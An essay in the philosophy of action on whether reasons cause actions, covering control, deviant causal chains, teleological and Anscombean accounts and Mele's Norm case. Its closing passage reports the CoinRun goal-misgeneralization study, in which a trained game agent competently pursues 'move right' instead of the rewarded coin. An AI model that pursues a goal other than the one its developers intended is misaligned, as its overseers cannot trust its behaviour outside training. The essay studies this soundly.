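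In both cases, if the mechanism removes a fraction *k* of the remaining error at each step, the error after *n* steps is 4 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ cm. In the first case *k* is one half, and in the second it is zero, but it can also fall in between. If she were half asleep herself, *k* might be one tenth, and her hand would still be about 2.9 cm off after three steps. This fits Hu's (2020) view in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* that control comes in degrees. Hu thinks our judgements about control depend on several things, including how accurate, reliable and flexible the process is. If so, causalists don't have to draw a sharp line between deviant and ordinary chains. There may well be no such line for a trembling hand or a slurred word. But the climber isn't a borderline case, because once he is unnerved, nothing he intends affects his grip.

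If the lamp hadn't been in the way, the error would have been zero at every step whatever the value of *k*, and her hand could have followed the same path in both cases. The cases differ in the way a driver who is ready to brake differs from one who has fainted at the wheel. On a straight road, we could watch both drivers all the way down the hill without seeing any difference between them.

Ginet can reply that he never said intentions leave movements uncorrected. Something does correct a reaching hand, and on his view the intention can accompany a corrected movement as easily as an uncorrected one. He could add that a woman whose arm was too numb for her to correct its movement might still be reaching for her glasses. Both points seem right. But if the intention only accompanies the movement, it can't be what brings her hand back to the glasses, and he would have to explain why her hand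 so reliably goes back to what she intends to get and not to the alarm clock next to it.

The corrections show that getting the glasses is the goal that steers her hand, but they leave part of the original question unanswered. If she wants the glasses for reading and also wants to save them from her friend's feet, both desires give her hand the same target. The error shrinks from 4 cm to 2, 1 and 0.5 whichever desire she is acting on, so no measurement of her hand, however fine, can show which one it is.

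Likewise, until she was inside the room, she would have taken the same steps whether she wanted the glasses or company. Her movements could then begin to distinguish the two wishes, since one led to the bedside table and the other to her friend's shoulder. But while she is reaching for the glasses, her movements would be the same whether she wanted to read or to keep the glasses safe.

A causalist might look for correction in her plans instead of her hand movements. Suppose she learned, halfway through the reach, that her friend would spend the next day in bed and couldn't tread on anything. If only her fear for the glasses was sustaining her intention, we might expect her to draw back her hand. But she would still want to read, and that desire could take over, just as Joe's wish to scare the cat might have taken over if his wife had been out. If she keeps reaching, she may have been doing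 so in order to read all along, or she may have only just started reaching for that reason.

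## Can an action be controlled without being caused?

The corrections that bring the woman's hand back to her glasses control a movement she has already begun. People also seem to control whether they begin. She could have stayed in the corridor, and it seems to have been up to her that she didn't. Causalists usually explain both sorts of control by saying that her desires, beliefs and intentions cause what she does in an appropriate way. Ginet thinks that nothing causes a free action, so causalists ask how, on his view, anyone could control whether a free action occurs.

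The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this charge about control from the charge that noncausalists can't say which reason was operative, and answering one need not answer the other. Someone who idly drums her fingers controls them, though she may have no reason to drum. The woman controls her reaching hand equally well whichever of her reasons she is acting on, so a complete account of control could fail to identify the operative reason. Ginet might also be right about reasons even if he had nothing to say about control.

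### An act that seems to be one's own doing

In a passage quoted on the website Information Philosopher, Ginet says that every action either is or begins with a causally simple mental act, meaning one that doesn't consist of one mental event causing others. In his example of opening a door, a volition, or act of will, causes his arm to push, and the push causes the door to open. So Ginet accepts that we control doors and arms by causing things to happen to them, and the objection about control applies only to the volition.

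On his view, a volition is an action because of its "actish" quality. Speaks (2009), in *Incompatibilism without agent causation*, compares saying a word to yourself with having the word pop into your mind. The word may be the same and equally distinct both times, but it seems as if you are making it occur only when you say it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginet holds that the actish quality of an experience makes it seem as if the agent caused the event, but doesn't literally represent the agent as causing it. Similarly, a headache can feel as if a band were tightening round your head without giving you the false impression that there is a band. Ginet needs some such distinction because he thinks that people cannot cause their own simple mental acts. If the actish quality represented them as causes, everyone who acted would be under an illusion. Agent-causalists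 such as Timothy O'Connor think that people do cause these acts, so they can take the experience at face value, and Ginet admits that this makes their view attractive.

The actish quality makes an event an action but doesn't by itself give the agent control over it. Ginet (1997), in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency*, defends "simple indeterminism", on which a person determines a simple mental event if it has the actish quality and earlier events don't determine it. O'Connor had objected that if nothing determines a volition, then the agent doesn't determine it either. Ginet replies that the agent determines it by *performing* it, and that this "by" isn't causal. A pianist makes a C major chord sound by pressing three keys, which causes the sound. She also makes the chord sound by making C, E and G sound together, but these notes don't cause the chord, because they are the chord. In the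 same way, Ginet says, his free mental acts are "ipso facto determined or controlled by me", provided nothing else determines them.

The chord example shows that we can make something happen without causing it, but it doesn't show that we do this when we perform a volition. We know what it is for three notes to sound together, and we can see that this is enough for a chord. For Ginet, performing a volition seems to be no more than being the subject of an event with the actish quality. O'Connor was asking whether that is enough for control when nothing else determines the event.

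The proviso also has an odd result for unfree actions. If a drinker's craving determines his volition to pour, Ginet's account doesn't give him control of that volition, yet he may fill the glass without spilling. Ginet can reply that the drinker controls the bottle, because his volitions cause its movements, but doesn't control the volitions. This seems right, and it means that moving skillfully is no evidence that someone controls whether she acts.

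### A volition produced by an electrode

This account faces an objection because Ginet concedes that direct brain stimulation could produce the actish feel. Suppose a surgeon stimulates the brain of a patient who has no desire or intention to raise her arm, and this produces in her a volition to raise it. The volition has the full actish feel, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it hardly seems to be an exercise of her agency.

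Real experiments have come fairly close to this. When Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of awake patients, they moved but reported that they hadn't made the movements themselves. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes a 2009 study in which Desmurget and colleagues produced a conscious intention to move by stimulating the parietal cortex, which is further back. Neither experiment is quite the philosophers' case, because Penfield's patients lacked the actish feeling, and intending to move isn't the same as seeming to make a volition occur. But together they suggest that the experience of agency has causes in the brain that a surgeon could in principle reach.

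Ginet has to say that the patient acts, because he holds that the actish quality is sufficient for action. He can add that she doesn't act freely or control her volition, because the surgeon determined it. He would be right about control, and having to call the event her action may be a tolerable drawback, since if asked what had happened, she would probably say that she had raised her arm and didn't know why.

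Causalists must also accept that people can act on states that someone else put into them. The hypnotised Marti still buys her hockey tickets intentionally. But her action depends on what she wants, even if she came to want it in an abnormal way, whereas the surgeon's patient has a volition that doesn't depend on anything she wants.

The case becomes harder for Ginet without the surgeon. Suppose the patient has the same volition, with the same feeling, but nothing causes it. The volition now meets both of Ginet's 1997 conditions, so he has to say that she controls it. Yet she doesn't seem to contribute anything she didn't contribute before. Similarly, if the host chose the music at a party, a guest didn't choose it, and she still wouldn't have chosen it if the radio had come on by itself.

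Ginet could answer that an absence sometimes does matter. Someone's signature doesn't bind her if she signs at gunpoint but does if there is no gun, although her hand moves the same way both times. On this reply, the patient performs the volition with or without the surgeon, who merely stops her performance from counting as control. But we think the signature binds when there is no gun because the signer could then have refused. To use the comparison, Ginet would have to show that the patient could have withheld her volition. We know only that it might not have occurred, which is also true of a radio that comes on by itself.

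We may be reluctant to say that the patient controls her volition partly because she has no desire to raise her arm. If she wanted to attract a nurse's attention, and intended her volition to help, it would be easier to believe that she was in control. But on Ginet's view, this desire and intention concern her reason for acting, and don't have to influence whether the volition occurs. If they don't influence that, it isn't clear how they could give her control over the volition.

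### Spontaneity and control as a basic fact

Hugh McCann rests control on two features of a basic action, such as a decision, rather than on a feeling. He holds that such an action is intrinsically intentional and that it is a spontaneous, creative undertaking by the agent. In his view, neither feature depends on what caused the action or on any causal structure within it.

The first feature doesn't help much with the electrode. If an event can be intrinsically intentional whatever its causes, a surgeon could presumably produce one in a patient who had no relevant desire or earlier intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that spontaneity must be the crucial feature. McCann could say that whatever the surgeon produces lacks spontaneity and therefore isn't a decision, however closely it resembles one. The same answer covers an event that merely happens in the patient with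 no surgeon involved. It isn't spontaneous in his sense because she doesn't undertake it, whereas she undertakes a real decision even though nothing causes it.

This answer draws the distinction in the right place, but McCann can't say what it consists in. He writes that spontaneity has "a certain sui generis character", meaning that we can't reduce it to anything else. A decision and a random event that resembled it might feel the same to the patient and look the same on the most detailed scan of her brain, yet McCann would still have to insist that only the decision was her doing.

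Other noncausalists accept this consequence. Thomas Pink and David Palmer take the exercise of control to be a fundamental feature of the world. According to the abstracts on PhilArchive, Palmer's *Free will and control* (2021) traces the charge against noncausalists to the assumption that control over action is causal, and David Widerker's *In Defense of Non-Causal Libertarianism* (2018) answers the complaint that noncausalists have no plausible account of control. If that assumption is false, causalists can't object to a theory of control merely because it doesn't mention causes. They need to show that control is causal. Causalists also rely on basic notions of their own, since few of them try to define causation and Davidson gave up hope of defining the "right way" for a reason to cause an action.

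Baril (2020) replies in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* that a theory on which every action involves an uncaused and irreducible act of will is circular, and so hardly intelligible. The charge of circularity seems too strong. It would be circular to define control as making decisions and then define decisions as exercises of control, but someone who says that control has no definition isn't defining it circularly.

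A better complaint is that a basic notion should still help us understand other things. If control consists in a causal process, we should expect people to have less of it when they are drunk or half asleep, since the process works badly then. A noncausalist can say that a drunk man misses the keyhole because his volitions no longer have their usual effects on his hand. But drink also seems to reduce people's control over what they *decide*. A noncausalist can add that the basic power to control one's decisions depends on the state of one's brain. That may be true, but the idea of a basic power gives us no reason to expect it.

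Baril's own account is noncausal in a more modest sense. It develops Frankfurt's idea of guidance as a readiness to step in, which Baril calls "standby control". In an example from Mele, Peter wakes to find himself sliding down a snowy hill because members of a fraternity he hopes to join have pushed him. He is happy with this and could stop himself at any time. Baril adds a child further down the slope. Peter sees that he will hit the child, lets himself keep sliding, and hits the child. It would be disingenuous for him to say that he did nothing and only let his body hit the child. On Baril's account, Peter acts because he endorses his movement, although no mental state of his set him moving. Baril calls this kind of control noncausal because the slide would have gone the same way without it.

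But Baril also requires Peter's endorsement to be "causally effective". If he had become paralysed without knowing it, he would not be in control, however much he approved of his slide. He must also be able to intervene directly. A woman who is pleased with her heart rate, and could lower it by meditating, isn't performing her heartbeat, because she would have to do something else to change it. So Baril's account gives a good reason to think that people can control a movement they don't cause, as long as they have the power to affect it.

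Ginet could not easily apply this account to volitions. An agent can be on standby during an event only if it lasts long enough for her to step in. Peter's slide lasts long enough for him to stop it, but a volition may be over before the agent could endorse or reject it.

### Is a caused action a matter of luck?

Ginet counters that causation would take control away. In his 2014 chapter *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?*, he argues this against Robert Kane, who thinks that free actions have causes that don't determine them. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the woman's desires and beliefs give her a 70 per cent chance of going into her friend's room. If she goes in, Ginet thinks, that is just a matter of chance.

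Speaks gives a principle that makes this argument more exact. Applied to the woman, it runs like this:

1. When she acts, she has no choice about what her desires and beliefs have been up to that moment.
2. If these states cause her to go in without determining that she will, and nothing else is causally relevant, she has no choice about whether they lead to her going in.
3. So she has no choice about going in.

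The second premise is the questionable one. Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* defends a similar idea with a case in which someone's moral motives favour one decision and her prudential motives favour the opposite one equally strongly. The events that could cause her decision make both outcomes equally probable, so they don't settle which decision she makes. If her control consists entirely in causation by those events, nothing about her settles it. Pereboom thinks noncausalists escape this objection because they don't hold that control has to be causal.

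Mark Balaguer, whom Pereboom is answering, imagines Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York, where he hopes to star on Broadway. If God rewound the world and replayed Ralph's decision a hundred times, Ralph would stay in about fifty replays and leave in the rest. Balaguer points out that Ralph himself chooses in every replay, consciously and on purpose, and doubts that we could want more control over a decision between evenly balanced options. Randolph Clarke argues similarly that nothing has to settle the matter beforehand, since Ralph settles it when he decides.

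Pereboom replies that Clarke can't count this as control, because Ralph's deciding to leave doesn't *cause* it to be the case that he decides to leave, and on the view Clarke is defending, control is a causal matter. This is a fair reply to someone who holds that view, but Clarke's suggestion is very close to Ginet's own claim that the agent determines her act by performing it. If that is a good description of control when nothing causes Ralph's decision, it is hard to see why it isn't also a good description when his hopes of Broadway helped to cause the decision.

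If an uncaused decision were replayed, Ralph would still stay in some replays and leave in others, and nothing about him beforehand would explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem of luck using two possible worlds that are exactly alike until someone decides to steal in one and not in the other. This version of the problem arises whether or not anything causes the decision, so it threatens Ginet's view as much as Kane's. To keep his advantage, Ginet has to make the narrower complaint that when a probabilistic cause does produce an action, an earlier event has produced it, not the agent.

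Justin Capes argued in 2017 that a cause that doesn't determine an action doesn't take away the agent's alternatives or stop her from being the action's source. The woman's desires leave her a 30 per cent chance of staying in the corridor. They are also her own, so their influence on her is nothing like the surgeon's. Capes thinks there can be no serious doubt that our actions have causes, including some beyond our control. If that is true of every action, Ginet's view implies that nobody has ever acted freely.

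Ginet could reply that a 30 per cent chance of her staying doesn't give her the *power* to stay. But his critics can say the same about the patient whose volition has no cause. Even if the volition might not have occurred, it doesn't follow that she could have withheld it. Ginet has to explain what a power requires beyond an open possibility, and Kane can use the same explanation unless it depends on the absence of causes.

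## Explaining by goals and by larger actions

According to Ginet, which desire an agent acts on depends on which one she intends her action to help satisfy. But people often explain what they are doing without mentioning a desire. A girl asked why she is going upstairs might say "to get my shoes" or "I'm getting ready to go out". George Wilson and Scott Sehon build a theory on answers that name a goal, like the first. Michael Thompson and Megan Fritts, following Anscombe, build one on answers that name a larger action that includes going upstairs, like the second. Neither theory explains the action by a causal link, so each needs another way to distinguish the reason she acts on from her other candidate reasons.

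### The goal and what it would have required

Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, gives the example of a girl named Josephine, who is running out to play when her father tells her that she needs shoes and that they are upstairs. She goes up in order to get them. This teleological explanation need not refer to any of her mental states. If we do say that she wanted her shoes, we are identifying her goal and perhaps saying why it mattered to her.

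Explaining by goals also works for the two-year-old who was a problem for Ginet, since her ball can be her goal whether or not she can think about her desires.

Sehon thinks we find Josephine's goal by looking for an account that makes her as rational as the facts allow. We assume that she does what suits her goals, given her circumstances and beliefs, and that her goals have some value for her. Without these assumptions, we could equally well suppose that she was going upstairs to get to France or to become Pope, as long as we credited her with strange enough beliefs. We may also have to revise our account. If she comes down barefoot with a favourite toy and says she didn't hear her father, we conclude that she went up for the toy.

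We also consider what she would have done if things had been slightly different. If she had believed her shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone there. Sehon uses the same test to show that blushing isn't directed at a goal. Someone who blushes when it happens to suit him would have blushed even if it hadn't.

According to Barry, Sehon thinks a true explanation by goals supports two conditionals, other things being equal. If reaching the goal had required different behaviour, the agent would have done that instead. And if she hadn't had the goal, she wouldn't have done what she did. Suppose Al is mowing his lawn to get even with his neighbour. If she could sleep through mowing but not hammering, he would have hammered instead. If he is mowing just to get the lawn done on a free morning, he wouldn't have. So Sehon can distinguish Al's two reasons without saying that either caused him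 to mow.

Wilson is less hostile to causes. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, explains that for Wilson a noncausalist can accept that reasons are causes in some sense of the word. Capraru reads him as mainly rejecting the claim that to explain an action by a reason is to explain it by a cause. In a sketch that Barry quotes, Wilson says that someone who wants a thing has a potential objective, and that a belief about how to get it gives him a potential plan. If he then acts *because* he has this desire and belief, he acts in order to reach the objective. But this is the "because" that Davidson asked about. Wilson can't explain it by a cause, so he has to treat it as saying what the person was aiming at, and his theory, like Sehon's, then depends on facts about aims.

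Some reasons don't look like aims. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, gives the example of a man who waves at a friend across the street because the friend has waved. The reason is something that has already happened. If we say that the man moved his arm in order to wave, we say what he was doing (waving, not swatting a fly) but not why he waved. Sehon says that a boy who shucks corn because his father told him to does it in order to fulfil his father's request, and he could likewise say that the man waved in order to return the greeting. Stoutland thinks such rewording distorts the explanation. It does sound laboured, but it can still distinguish two reasons for the same action. Someone who sends her neighbour flowers may be thanking him for feeding the cat and not for a lift to the hospital, and her goal can include what she is thanking him for.

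### What makes the conditionals true?

The conditional about what someone would have done without the goal is unreliable when another goal would have led them to do the same thing. Joe would have turned up his radio to scare the cat if his wife had been out, and perhaps to annoy her if the cat had been out, so we can't use either case to work out which he was trying to do.

The conditional about different behaviour does better. Suppose Joe's wife didn't mind loud music but couldn't stand opera, the cat minded only the volume, and Joe knew all this. If he was out to annoy his wife and hadn't thought of the cat, he would have changed the station. If he was out to scare the cat, he would have turned up the volume. The test is less reliable if he has both aims in mind, as Al does with his two reasons. Joe would then have to choose between opera and volume, and choosing opera might show only that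 he would rather annoy his wife when he can't do both.

Barry has a different sort of case. Robyn's cat is on her keyboard, and she is so afraid of it that there is less than a 5 per cent chance she will act. She decides to wave it away, manages to wave her hand just as she intended, and the cat jumps down. She clearly moved the cat intentionally, although she would have sat still in most of the ways things might have gone. Sehon could exclude her fear with an "other things being equal" clause, but the case suggests that facts about what she would have done are evidence of her aim and don't constitute it.

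Sehon agrees, so he needs something else to make the conditionals true. He writes that "the relevant counterfactuals are grounded in the teleological facts" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). On his view, Joe would have changed the station because he was aiming to annoy his wife, and there need be no more basic fact that makes this his aim. The reviewer objects that what Joe would have done seems to depend on which reasons he had. This is right about the case in which his wife is out, since he would still have turned up the radio because of a standing wish to scare the cat, though he was not actually aiming to scare it. But Sehon could restrict his claim to the conditionals that depend on Joe's aim, such as the one about opera.

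A causalist explains differently why Joe would have changed the station. On this view, his wish to annoy his wife was controlling what he did, so if something else had annoyed her, he would have done that instead. Both explanations fit everything Joe does. Löhrer and Sehon described this stalemate, and breaking it would require an independent reason to prefer one explanation.

Capraru looks for one in the fact that people so often do what they have reason to do. Wilson calls it "a fundamental fact about genuine agency" that someone who sees no objective in doing a thing won't even try to do it. But people would also often have acted differently if they had had strong enough reasons to, and Capraru doubts that this fact is fundamental. Suppose someone short of sleep eats a whole meringue pie he meant to share with his guests, and the next day, having slept, eats sensibly. The sleep explains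 his good sense on the second day.

Sehon accepts that each piece of rational behaviour has a causal story behind it, but argues that these stories have nothing in common from the standpoint of physical science. Capraru compares this with natural selection, which physics will probably never describe in general terms. We don't conclude from this that organisms' adaptation to their surroundings is a basic fact. Cognitive science might describe what the causal stories have in common even if physics can't. Stoutland quotes Sehon's admission that, on his view, the principles of rational behaviour hold of people as a "brute, irreducible fact", and that a theory which derived those principles from physical science would be better, other things being equal.

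A defender of basic goals could fairly say that sleep makes a person *able* to direct his behaviour, which does not explain what directing it consists in. But if a night's sleep restores the fit between someone's goals and his behaviour, it is natural to think that it has restored some process by which his goals affect what he does.

### Norm and the Martians

Alfred Mele devised a case in which someone's behaviour serves his goal but somebody else produces the behaviour. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians learn his intention by reading his mind, then paralyse his body and use electrical jolts to move his muscles and joints so that he goes up the ladder. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

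Norm intends to climb the ladder and has a good reason to, and his body goes up it just as he planned. The conditionals also seem to hold. If he had thought the hat was in the garage, he would have intended to go there, and the Martians would have walked him there. The teleological account therefore seems to imply that he is climbing the ladder in order to get his hat. Yet he doesn't seem to be climbing at all, because the Martians are moving his body.

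Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. He argues that if Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger to kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible for squeezing it, which is evidence that the squeezing was his action. The reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for the squeezing only if we already thought he did it. We might also blame him severely for what he was about to do, as we would blame a man whose gun jammed, without deciding who moved his finger.

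Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a microscopic device in the finger that can move it in all the ways she used to. A second device, in her brain, detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes it move just as she had planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions, and that we should say the same about Norm.

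The reviewer objects to this with the example of Jaya, whose neurological disorder stops all her intentions from reaching her muscles. She has a similar device, with parts wherever her body needs them. When she intends to raise her hand, the computer makes it rise. The reviewer thinks forming the intention is Jaya's action but raising her hand is not, and that Jane isn't moving her finger either.

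Sehon seems to be right about Jane, and probably about Jaya too. Everyone's intentions reach the muscles through something, and if a wire reliably does what a nerve did, it is hard to see why the wire should turn an action into something that merely happens. But this doesn't help Sehon with Norm, because the Martians, unlike a wire, decide whether to go along with what Norm intends. If his foot slipped on a rung, they would be the ones to put it back. They are like the person who reads a woman's intention off her brain and works her muscles to match it. If they had no choice about responding, and responded to every small adjustment Norm tried to make, his case would be much closer to Jane's.

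So a person can have a goal, intend to reach it by what his body is doing, and satisfy the conditionals while someone else controls his body. The hypnotised Marti, by contrast, controls her own body, but someone else gave her the goal.

Norm's case doesn't show that causalism is true. Barry writes that Norm's goals are not causally related to his behaviour, but this seems wrong, since the Martians move his body because of what they find in his mind. His intention is among the causes of his going up the ladder, so a causalist who asks only for a cause gets the case wrong too. The case is another deviant causal chain, but a causalist can look for what went wrong between Norm's intention and the movement of his legs. Sehon could say that the Martians, not Norm, are directing his legs toward the hat. This seems right, but since they and Norm share the goal, Sehon would have to say what makes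 them the ones directing. The obvious answer is that they control the legs, but control is hard to explain without mentioning causes.

The reviewer also proposed two variants. In one, the Martians move Norm up the ladder before he has any desire or intention to climb it, although he would soon have decided to do so. Sehon grants that Norm isn't acting in this case, because he would be amazed to find his body walking to the ladder, and we can't make sense of that amazement if climbing it is his goal. The reviewer replies that people's own behaviour often surprises them. For example, the reviewer, deep in thought, ends up by the stove and is amazed to be there, though someone who knows the reviewer well can see that the smell of fresh cookies explains it.

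In the other variant, Norm wants to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians move him up the ladder before he has decided to climb it. The reviewer expects Sehon to say that Norm acts, since he now has a relevant desire, and finds it puzzling that adding a desire could turn a mere happening into an action. But Sehon has a better answer, which is to deny that Norm is acting, on the same grounds as before. Norm hasn't decided to climb the ladder, so he would probably be just as amazed. Similarly, if someone carried the woman who wants her glasses into her friend's room, her wanting them wouldn't mean that she had gone in to get them.

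This answer doesn't help with the original case, in which Norm thinks he is climbing the ladder in the ordinary way and isn't surprised. So an agent's lack of surprise can't show that he is in control.

### The man at the pump

People are rarely amazed at what their bodies are doing because they normally have what Anscombe called practical knowledge of it. She made this knowledge central to her account of reasons. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to operate a pump, operates the pump to replenish a house's water supply, and replenishes it to poison the people who live there. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that each of these ends gives his reason for what he does as a means to it. He is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. His reason is part of the structure of what he is doing, not a separate thing that set his arm moving, and his action has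 this structure because he understands it this way.

In Singh's simpler example, someone waves to get a friend's attention. A causalist says that she wants his attention, believes that waving will get it, and waves because this desire and belief cause her to, in the right way. On Anscombe's view, it is enough that she understands herself, in waving, as getting his attention. Anscombe calls this understanding a cause of the action, but in the sense in which Aristotle counted a thing's form among its causes. It makes her arm's movements part of an attempt to get his attention, but it doesn't produce those movements.

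Anscombe thought Davidson would never find the right way for a reason to cause an action, because "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'". Whatever connection he found, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. But we can also ask this when we know how the agent understands her action. The woman who goes to the egg stand understands herself as shopping for omelettes, but she goes because she likes the person who runs it, and we can still ask whether she went for the sake of the omelettes.

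Anscombe would have to answer that she did. As Singh points out, on Anscombe's view people can't be mistaken about the reasons for which they act. Something a person is unaware of may cause their action, but it can't be their reason, even if a psychoanalyst later persuades them that it was. Anscombe can therefore clearly distinguish an operative reason from a mere candidate, but only by denying something that nearly everyone else in the dispute accepts. On her view, if Al sincerely thinks he is catching up on his chores, he can't be mowing out of spite without knowing it.

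### Cracking eggs and making omelettes

Fritts keeps the idea that reasons belong to the structure of actions but allows that people can be wrong about them. She adopts "naïve action theory" from Thompson and Eric Wiland, on which a person's reasons for an action are larger actions she is engaged in. Suppose someone is making omelettes for dinner. Cracking eggs is part of making omelettes, so she cracks the eggs. The conclusion of this practical reasoning is the action itself, not a judgement that she ought to crack some eggs.

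On this view, desires matter only when they serve something the person is doing. Someone who is trying to gain weight may want to skip dinner but not count that desire as a reason to skip it. She may also book a root canal as part of looking after her teeth without being aware of any desire it would satisfy.

Fritts holds that a larger action explains a smaller one the way a structure explains the position of something within it. For example, two ice cream vendors end up side by side in the middle of a beach. The distribution of customers explains their position, together with the fact that each vendor does as well there as the other's presence allows. We needn't know how either vendor got there. Wiland had said that a larger action explains a smaller one by putting it in context, but Fritts points out that a false context can also make sense of something. To meet Davidson's challenge, she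 has to say when the larger action we cite is the true one.

Suppose the woman making omelettes is also saving eggshells for her tomato plants. By Fritts's definition, both activities are candidate reasons for cracking eggs, because she is engaged in each and believes she can further it now by cracking them. But she may be cracking them only for the omelettes, and keeping the shells because she will have them anyway.

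The larger actions don't settle this by themselves. Fritts says the operative reasons are the activities the agent is *trying* to further, and that the smaller action is part of those activities and not of the others. But "trying to further" brings back the goal or intention that the larger action was supposed to replace. We also still need to know in what sense cracking the eggs is part of making the omelettes but not of feeding the tomatoes, since both activities use part of the eggs.

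The outcome doesn't settle it either. Fritts imagines Anaya, who is building a house so badly that she will end up with a large wooden crate. While she works, she is still building a house, not a crate. Similarly, if the omelettes burn and the tomatoes flourish, the woman may still have cracked the eggs only for the omelettes.

So Fritts, like Sehon, turns to conditionals. In her example, a shopper is buying eggs for omelettes, although she is also planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper for which she will one day need eggs. If her partner phoned to say he no longer wanted omelettes, she might put the eggs back. If somebody asked about the paper, she might say that she should get round to it some time this year. Sehon thinks the shopper's goal makes such conditionals true. Fritts finds basic facts about goals mysterious, and holds instead that the conditionals make it true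 that the shopper is buying the eggs for the omelettes.

Because of this reversal, back-up reasons are a more serious problem for Fritts than for Sehon. If the egg seller had been away, the woman who likes the seller would apparently still have gone to the stand, for the omelettes. Fritts replies that something else would have had to change for the omelettes to become her reason. In the nearest possibility, where only the seller's absence is different, she would have stayed at home.

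Capraru answers with an example in which the back-up needs no such extra change. Every Thursday a supermarket sells avocados at a 30 per cent discount, and he goes there to buy them. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, but never thinks about it, because he has already decided to go for the avocados. If the sale had been cancelled, he would have looked at his checklist, as he always does when he is unsure whether to go, seen yogurt on it, and gone.

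This seems a good counterexample. He already has the checklist and the habit of using it, so a possibility in which he stays at home differs more from what actually happened than one in which he goes for the yogurt. The same may be true of the egg stand. If the woman needs eggs for dinner and knows it, she would have to act out of character to stay at home just because the seller was away.

Fritts reports an objection from Sarah Paul, who asks what makes the conditionals true and suggests that causal processes do. Fritts replies that some well-known theories of conditionals don't appeal to causes. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the nearest possibility in which A does. David Lewis measured nearness by how far a possibility departs from the actual laws of nature and actual facts.

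These theories specify when a conditional is true, but Paul could still ask why this one is true of this shopper. Why, in the nearest possibility in which her partner phones, does she put the eggs back rather than buy them and drop them in the road? The obvious answer describes how she would take in the news and change what she was doing, which sounds like a causal process.

Relying on Lewis is also awkward for a noncausalist, because he explained causation itself in terms of conditionals. As Capraru notes, if one thing causes another whenever the second wouldn't have happened without the first, then the conditionals that connect reasons to actions make those reasons causes. Fritts answers a similar objection by saying that causalists such as Davidson make a stronger claim, that the reason *produces* the action. This is a fair reply to Davidson, but Fritts would have little disagreement with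 a causalist who says only that the operative reason makes a difference to what the agent does.

### Causes that the explanation takes for granted

Fritts holds that an explanation can be noncausal even when a complete causal account of the same thing is available, and she doesn't deny that actions have causes. This leaves room for the middle position of the philosopher Lilian O'Brien, who holds that intentions must cause the actions they explain but don't explain them causally. On her view, when people ask for someone's reason and get an answer, they presuppose that the intention caused the action, but what explains the action is how it made sense to the person who did it.

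An explanation can depend on a fact that isn't part of it. When a football referee says that a goal doesn't count because the scorer was offside, everyone takes for granted that the ball went into the net, since otherwise there would be no goal to disallow. But the ball's going in doesn't explain why the goal doesn't count. Similarly, when the woman tells her friend that she came in for her glasses, she may be taking for granted that her intention caused her to go in, and telling him only what she saw as the point of going in.

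O'Brien's position deals more easily than Ginet's with the woman who goes in because she wants company, while her intention to get her glasses has no effect. If explaining her action by that intention presupposes that the intention caused it, then "to get my glasses" doesn't explain why she went in, which seems right. O'Brien can also accept Anscombe's point that a reason shows how an action made sense to the agent.

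The position is harder to defend when there are two intentions. Suppose that the woman intends both to get her glasses and to wake her friend, but only the first intention moves her. Presupposing that *some* intention moved her doesn't help, because that is true whichever explanation we give. O'Brien has to say that the true explanation names the intention that moved her. But then a causal fact distinguishes the reason she acted on from the other one, which is most of what Davidson wanted.

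O'Brien and Davidson may disagree less than they seem to. As Capraru allows, causation may be what makes a reason operative even if people don't *mean* anything causal when they cite one. So O'Brien could be right about what the woman is telling her friend, even if Davidson is right about what makes it true.

Norm's case is a problem for this position too. His intention is among the causes of his going up the ladder, and doing so makes sense to him. If he still isn't the one climbing, O'Brien must presuppose more than that the intention is a cause, and the natural addition is that Norm's intention was controlling his legs.

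## What would make something a learned policy's reason for acting?

Norm, whose body the Martians walk up the ladder, could tell us that he wanted his hat. A program that has learned to play a video game usually can't tell us anything, but the people who train such programs still face something like Davidson's problem. Training gives the program a learned policy for choosing its moves, and more than one aim may fit everything the program did during training.

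### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to play a game called CoinRun. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and those that lead to a numerical reward become more likely. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the network learned to get there reliably. No one could tell from its behavior in training whether it was going right to get the coin or to get to the end.

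The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network generally went past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way, so it hadn't lost its skills in unfamiliar levels. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that earned the reward.

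A player that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive until it hit the coin by accident.

Ruling out the coin still leaves several possible aims. To test whether the network was heading for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The player reached it 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. "Move right" therefore fits the behaviour better than "get to the wall", although other aims could fit equally well.

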